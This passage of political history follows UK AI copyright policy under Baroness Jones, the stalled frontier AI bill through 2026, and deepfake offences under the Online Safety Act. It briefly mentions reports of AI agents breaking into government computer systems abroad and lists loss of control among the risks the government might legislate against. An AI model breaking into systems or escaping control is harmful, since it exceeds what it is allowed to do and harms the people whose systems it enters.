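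Kidron replied that this was the first she had heard of the concessions, which were welcome but did not amount to a real change. Her new text, Amendment 49F, no longer required regulations. It required ministers to make a statement to the Commons within three months of the report, on matters such as the scale of copyright infringement, and to bring forward a draft bill. Kidron called it a "just in case" and said she would have preferred 49D. Jones thought the statement unnecessary because the impact assessment would cover the same matters, and said that requiring a draft bill would prejudge the consultation. Camrose said the official opposition could not go on with protracted ping-pong, but the amendment passed by 242 votes to 116.

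MPs rejected Amendment 49F the next day. On 4 June Jones offered to write her commitments into the Bill as Amendments 49H to 49M, according to Hansard, and the Lords voted by 221 to 116 to insist on 49F.

By then some of the criticism was coming from her own side. Lord Knight, who had stood in for Jones on the DPDI Bill, criticised the government's handling but exempted her from blame. Lord Pannick, a crossbench barrister, recalled in the debate of 4 June that Knight had used the word "appallingly" (Hansard). Pannick wondered whether ministers were worried about the American government, which was keen to protect its AI companies. Jones's own explanation was that Britain needed a system that would work internationally.

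### The settlement of 11 June

If each House had insisted again, the whole Bill would have been lost. On 10 June the Commons instead adopted the offer Jones had made the week before, as Amendments 49P to 49T.

The crossbench composer Lord Berkeley of Knighton made a last attempt the next day. According to Hansard, his amendment would have required AI firms to publish a statement about the copyright works they used and how they got them, except for works they had licensed. Jones told him that the government's plan would give owners as much protection as possible "via transparency, enforcement and remuneration", and that the government's report would propose how to do this. She also promised a cross-party parliamentary working group. The Lords then accepted the government's amendments, which became law with the rest of the Bill on 19 June.

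Part 7 of the Act, *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, gave ministers nine months to publish the report. They had to consider all four options from the consultation and any alternatives they thought appropriate. They also had to make proposals on five subjects:

- technical ways for owners to control the use of their work
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data
- disclosure by developers
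- licensing
- enforcement, including by a regulator

Each set of proposals had to deal with AI systems developed abroad. The Act separately required the economic impact assessment and the six-month progress statement.

Kidron did not secure a disclosure duty on AI companies, a power for ministers to create one, or a deadline for a bill. She had told peers on 2 June that winning would mean getting one of her amendments into the Bill, and by that measure she lost. Her campaign probably did more to change the government's mind about the opt-out, but the Act did not include that change.

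### The letter to Lord Forsyth

On 11 June, the Conservative peer Lord Forsyth asked Jones why the government, if it did not want to be forced to act immediately, would not take a power to act later. She replied that "the powers we already have are sufficient" to make regulations once the work was finished, according to Hansard.

Jones corrected this in a letter to Forsyth on 16 June. She said ministers did not already have a specific power to make regulations on transparency, though her words might have suggested they did. She had meant that the government could bring a new bill to Parliament. She apologised for any confusion and placed a copy of the letter in the libraries of the House.

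The difference mattered because a specific power would have let ministers make regulations fairly quickly, without having to find time for a new bill. Any government can introduce a bill, so the corrected answer gave Forsyth no reason for refusing the power he had described. It also came five days after peers had stopped resisting, though they might well have given way anyway, since the Conservative front bench was already reluctant to keep fighting. Jones did correct the record promptly and did not try to defend what she had said.

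### What the government did next

Jones left office in September 2025, and the parliamentary working group first met in November. The government published its progress statement on 15 December, a few days before the deadline.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, of which Knight was a member, published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* on 6 March 2026. The committee urged the government to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and to build its policy around licensing, according to *AI and copyright* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their training data than the high-level summaries that EU law requires. The committee's position on the central question was much the same as Kidron's.

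The government published its own report on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed. It had received 11,520 responses, and only 10% favoured leaving the law as it was. Most respondents had rejected the exception with an opt-out, and ministers formally dropped it as their preferred option without choosing another. They said they would not reform copyright law until they were confident a change would help both the economy and the public, and proposed to gather more evidence.

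On transparency, they agreed that disclosure could help owners assert their rights, but proposed only to develop "best practice" with industry and to watch what other countries did. They would not intervene in the licensing market for now. They would consider a regulator if Parliament legislated, and for systems developed abroad they proposed to keep monitoring foreign laws and court cases.

This may have been enough to comply with the Act, which required proposals but not substantial ones. It fell well short of what Jones had led Berkeley to expect. Ministers gave reasons for caution, including the unsettled American cases and weak evidence on whether a looser law would attract investment. Those uncertainties are a good reason not to create a new copyright exception, but they are much less relevant to whether a developer should have to tell a novelist that it copied her book.

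In May the government confirmed its position in its reply to the Lords committee. Baroness Keeley, the committee's chair, welcomed the end of the government's preference for an opt-out and said it now needed to create the right conditions for licensing (WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026)). In August ministers answered Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a statutory duty of disclosure and had attracted more than 10,000 signatures. They offered to look at best practice on transparency in a review they had announced in March.

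The review had still not appeared by 13 October 2026, when Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee that covers digital policy and culture, wrote to the minister for the creative industries. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked when he would publish the review and what had happened to a consultation, due that summer, on digital copies of people's voices and faces. Departments had recently been reorganised, and she also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

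## Frontier AI law and AI-generated harms online, July 2024 to 2026

Jones also inherited Labour's promise of a law on frontier AI. She gave her fullest account of it on 30 July 2024, when Lord Knight asked how the government planned to regulate AI. The government had not introduced the law by December 2026, when the business secretary rejected the idea in a BBC interview.

### A law for "a handful of companies"

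Jones said the law would put "targeted requirements on a handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems and place the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, on a statutory footing. The government would consult the public first. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, she presents the law as a commitment from the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. In that speech, the King had said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

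The Institute was a unit inside DSIT, so ministers could redirect or close it without asking Parliament. A statutory footing would have made that harder, but would not by itself have given the Institute a right to access developers' models. Jones did not say whether the "requirements" would grant one.

Camrose, now in opposition, asked Jones for her view of the gap in AI investment between Britain and the EU, and of Meta's decision to pause some AI training because of the EU's AI Act. She answered that the EU had passed a comprehensive law, while Britain wanted a "highly targeted" one on the safety risks of the most powerful models.

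Her other replies fitted badly with a bill that was supposed to cover only a handful of companies. Within a few minutes she gave three peers reason to expect something from it, though she was new to the job and probably being polite. Clement-Jones wanted safeguards against live facial recognition, which the EU restricts. Jones said that each country should decide for itself, and that data protection, equality and human rights law already governed it in Britain, along with police guidance, but that privacy would come up when the government prepared the new legislation. Lord Evans, a crossbencher, worried that officials who relied on AI would become less objective and accountable. Jones told him that peers would debate this when they had the draft legislation. She also told Lord Holmes that the consultation on the new law would cover copyright.

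On 10 April 2025, Jones answered a written question from Baroness Griffin, a Labour peer, about plans for an ethical framework for AI. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she replied that responsible and ethical AI would give businesses and consumers confidence, and called AI assurance, the testing and checking of systems, "crucial". Later that month, Vallance told peers that the promised bill would not deal with assurance tools.

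### How the promise weakened

Vallance gave most of the later answers on the bill while Jones was a minister. On 17 October 2024 he said it would cover only the most advanced general-purpose models, and that "an extensive consultation process" would start in the next few months (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). When a Green peer asked about facial recognition, Vallance said other rules already covered it. Baroness Stowell feared that regulating the most powerful models would keep smaller competitors out of the market. Camrose said developers could move their work to another country. Vallance agreed that rules would have to be compatible internationally, and was encouraged that the United States seemed to be developing regulation similar to Britain's.

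Donald Trump won the US presidential election less than three weeks later and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office. That must have made a British law harder to defend, though Vallance did not give it as a reason in his later answers.

On 10 February 2025, Vallance told the House that the government was still committed to legislating and was "continuing to refine the proposals" (Hansard, 2025). Camrose complained that Labour kept promising a bill without saying what it would do, leaving AI companies and copyright holders uncertain. The complaint was fair, although Camrose had argued for delay as the minister a year earlier. Lord Patel, a crossbencher, then asked which areas needed a new law. Vallance said that existing regulators and the Data Bill covered the other areas, "leaving frontier model control as the unregulated area".

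On 29 April Vallance promised a consultation "later this year" (Hansard (2025)). Camrose asked about the bill's scope, timing and purpose. On scope, Vallance said the bill would look at artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could do most of what people can, and at other new, cutting-edge AI.

By 21 July the government was still preparing the consultation. Clement-Jones read out a warning from Vallance's secretary of state that hackers and fraudsters were already using AI to cause "real, tangible harms", and asked why ministers were not moving faster. Vallance agreed it was urgent but said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Hansard, 2025). Viscount Colville complained that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model without the safety documentation the large companies had promised at the Bletchley summit, and asked whether this strengthened the case for compulsory safety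 testing. Vallance replied by describing the voluntary work of the Institute, which the government had renamed the AI Security Institute that February. He also spoke of "a more widespread AI Bill", which sounds broader than the one he had described in October.

Jones left the government in September. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who then answered for DSIT in the Lords, said on 17 November that she could not confirm the timing of any bill. About eighteen months after the election, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked how the government would regulate superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). Clement-Jones pointed out that peers had seen neither the consultation nor a draft law. Although Jones had said in 2024 that the government would bring forward a consultation, Lloyd promised to keep peers informed "should and when" it did so, according to Hansard.

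The charge of delay is hard to rebut. A law on frontier AI is difficult to write, and a bad one could do harm, but a consultation paper is the usual way to get help with a difficult subject and does not commit a government to a particular bill. DSIT published one on copyright within six months of the election.

### The case for existing regulators

In June 2026 Holmes opened a short debate on whether Britain needed a single AI law for the whole economy. The minister who replied gave the fullest defence of the government's approach. She said AI has many uses and each regulator understands the risks, customers and competition in its own sector, so she thought the government should regulate most AI "at the point of use", where a hospital or bank applies it. In January the government had written to 19 regulators asking each for a plan for safe innovation. A new Regulating for Growth Bill would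 let companies test products under relaxed rules, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates.

Holmes asked what happened in areas with no regulator, such as recruitment. The minister said that consistency was not always the most important principle and that regulators had to balance several aims, but this did not answer his question about areas without a regulator.

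The minister's case had a larger gap, because it did not explain why the government had stopped planning a law for the makers of the most powerful AI models. In 2024 Jones and Vallance had wanted such a law, with existing regulators dealing with the uses of AI. Labour had never proposed to replace those regulators, so reasons for trusting them did not explain the change. Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". At the end of the debate, a Conservative peer asked the minister why the policy had changed, and the minister repeated that regulators knew their sectors.

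Not all peers at the debate wanted to revive the bill. One thought it was unnecessary because the AI company Anthropic had voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. He also warned that more rules would favour large companies that could afford compliance departments. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, said that the Institute had been the only government body outside the United States to get access to the model, but that a future prime minister could shut it overnight. He had drafted a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body. Jones had announced a very similar plan as government policy two years earlier.

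The position had not changed by 16 July. Ministers would legislate "where we need to" and preferred rules specific to each context, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Autumn 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, and reports of AI agents breaking into government computer systems abroad soon increased the pressure for a law. In September a government spokesperson conceded that nobody should assume the existing rules "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

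Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was less encouraging at the Labour conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said in the same article that this overstated the law, because training on unlicensed work is unlikely to be a crime. The limits Narayan described also do little for public safety, because most of the models people use in Britain come from abroad.

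On 12 October he was firmer, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) and telling companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. In his statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), he promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government might use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the Lords, to deal with AI-driven attacks and loss of control. An AI Taskforce under Vallance would report to the prime minister. Baroness Twycross, who had promised in March 2024 that Labour would require safety reports from frontier developers, made the same statement in the Lords.

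The government then tabled a new clause for the cyber bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refuse. For example, if an energy company relied on a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Smith objected that ministers had introduced the clause at the last stage where peers could make substantial changes, leaving perhaps one day to examine it. The objection is reasonable, given that the government had spent two years saying it must not rush. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords was due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

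The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. The government had no legal right to examine a model before its release and no power to stop its deployment, and developers had no duty to report serious incidents. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but noted that it was not a regulator. The institute relied on voluntary co-operation, which did not guarantee access to new models, or any action when it disagreed with a company about the risks. Jones's "targeted requirements" might have filled some of these gaps, but the government never published a draft showing which.

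On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that the government was not legislating on AI because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it did (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He said that no country could do it alone and that the government should not legally require independent testing before release. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

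Reynolds's argument is better than the one about existing regulators because it is at least about frontier models. Britain has no leading developer of its own and needs foreign models to find weaknesses in its software. But there is limited evidence on how much access Britain would lose by passing a law. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has an AI Act and Britain does not, but the gap is only four percentage points, and the Act probably explains at most part of it. A British law could still provoke a stronger reaction, particularly from Washington. But access that depends on goodwill is not very secure either. Narayan had told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks negotiating with the companies and the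 American government to keep it.

### Deepfakes, chatbots and the Online Safety Act

Jones's full title at DSIT was Minister for the Future Digital Economy and Online Safety. Her main tool against AI-generated harm was the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media platforms and search engines to reduce the risk of illegal content. The Act treats AI-generated pictures posted by users the same way as photographs they post.

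On 30 July 2024, Knight asked her about deepfakes intended to distort elections and whether the government would extend regulation to political advertising. She said that the systems protecting that month's general election had been robust. She added that the Act would in future make platforms swiftly remove illegal misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated material. The government was still assessing whether it needed more legislation.

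Her answer depended on the word "illegal". The Act does not ban false political content as such. A platform has to remove a faked video of a candidate only if posting it is an offence, such as interference by a foreign state or knowingly sending a false message to cause someone real harm. A British activist who fakes a clip to win votes might commit neither offence. The regulator, Ofcom, also could not enforce the duties until March 2025.

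The Act was harder to apply to chatbots because Parliament had designed it mainly for services where users see each other's posts. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covered chatbots that search the web and those that users create and share with each other. A chatbot that only responds to one person and does not search the web could fall outside it. In January 2026 users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children. The following month the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

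Jones had backed Kidron's proposed offences on AI tools that produce images of child sexual abuse. In February 2025 the government included in its Crime and Policing Bill an offence of making, possessing or supplying tools designed for that purpose. It was a Home Office bill, so other ministers handled it. Vallance cited it that July as evidence that the government was acting urgently on AI.

The new offences on sexual deepfakes went into Jones's Data Bill, but they were largely the work of Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer. It was already a crime to share a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, but not to make one. Owen introduced a private member's bill in 2024 to criminalise making such images, then pursued the change through amendments to the Data Bill. She wanted the offence to depend on whether the victim had consented, so that prosecutors would not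 have to prove that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause distress. Lord Ponsonby, a justice minister, handled the amendments for the government in the Lords.

Section 138 of the Act makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. Jones had warned peers that the copyright dispute was delaying these offences, but the government then took until February 2026 to bring them into force, after the outcry over Grok. The offences apply to the people who make or request the images, and the tools have remained a problem. In his October statement, Narayan said that people were using "nudification" tools to humiliate and blackmail others.

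### Back-bench questions and Acas

On 17 November 2025, after Lloyd declined to give a date for the AI bill, Jones, by then a back-bencher, asked her whether ministers were regularly stress-testing the threats from people who misuse AI. She also asked for reassurance that there would be no "catastrophic incidents in this country", and whether the lessons would inform "any future legislation" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

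Jones was asking her successor, Lloyd, about a bill that Jones had once announced herself, but she didn't press for it. Lloyd did not promise that a catastrophe would not happen, and no minister could honestly have done so. She replied that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and worked closely with the government's cyber and defence experts. Its research would "continue to inform our approach", she said, which left open whether the government would legislate.

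In a question on 25 February 2026, Jones welcomed the government's new AI and the Future of Work Unit but did not want a "one size fits all" approach, because AI would create different opportunities in different parts of the country. She said people would need help to find better jobs relevant to their local economy (Hansard's *AI* (2026)). Lord Leong, who had promised urgent regulation of AI while in opposition, answered for the government.

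She became chair of Acas, the public body that helps employers and workers settle disputes, on 1 April. In the government's announcement, *Baroness Maggie Jones appointed new chair of Acas*, she says she has supported the cause of improving working life since her early days as a union official. The announcement says Acas will play an important part in helping employers carry out the new Employment Rights Act. Acas also deals with individual cases, and a worker dismissed by an automated decision must normally contact it before taking the employer to a tribunal.
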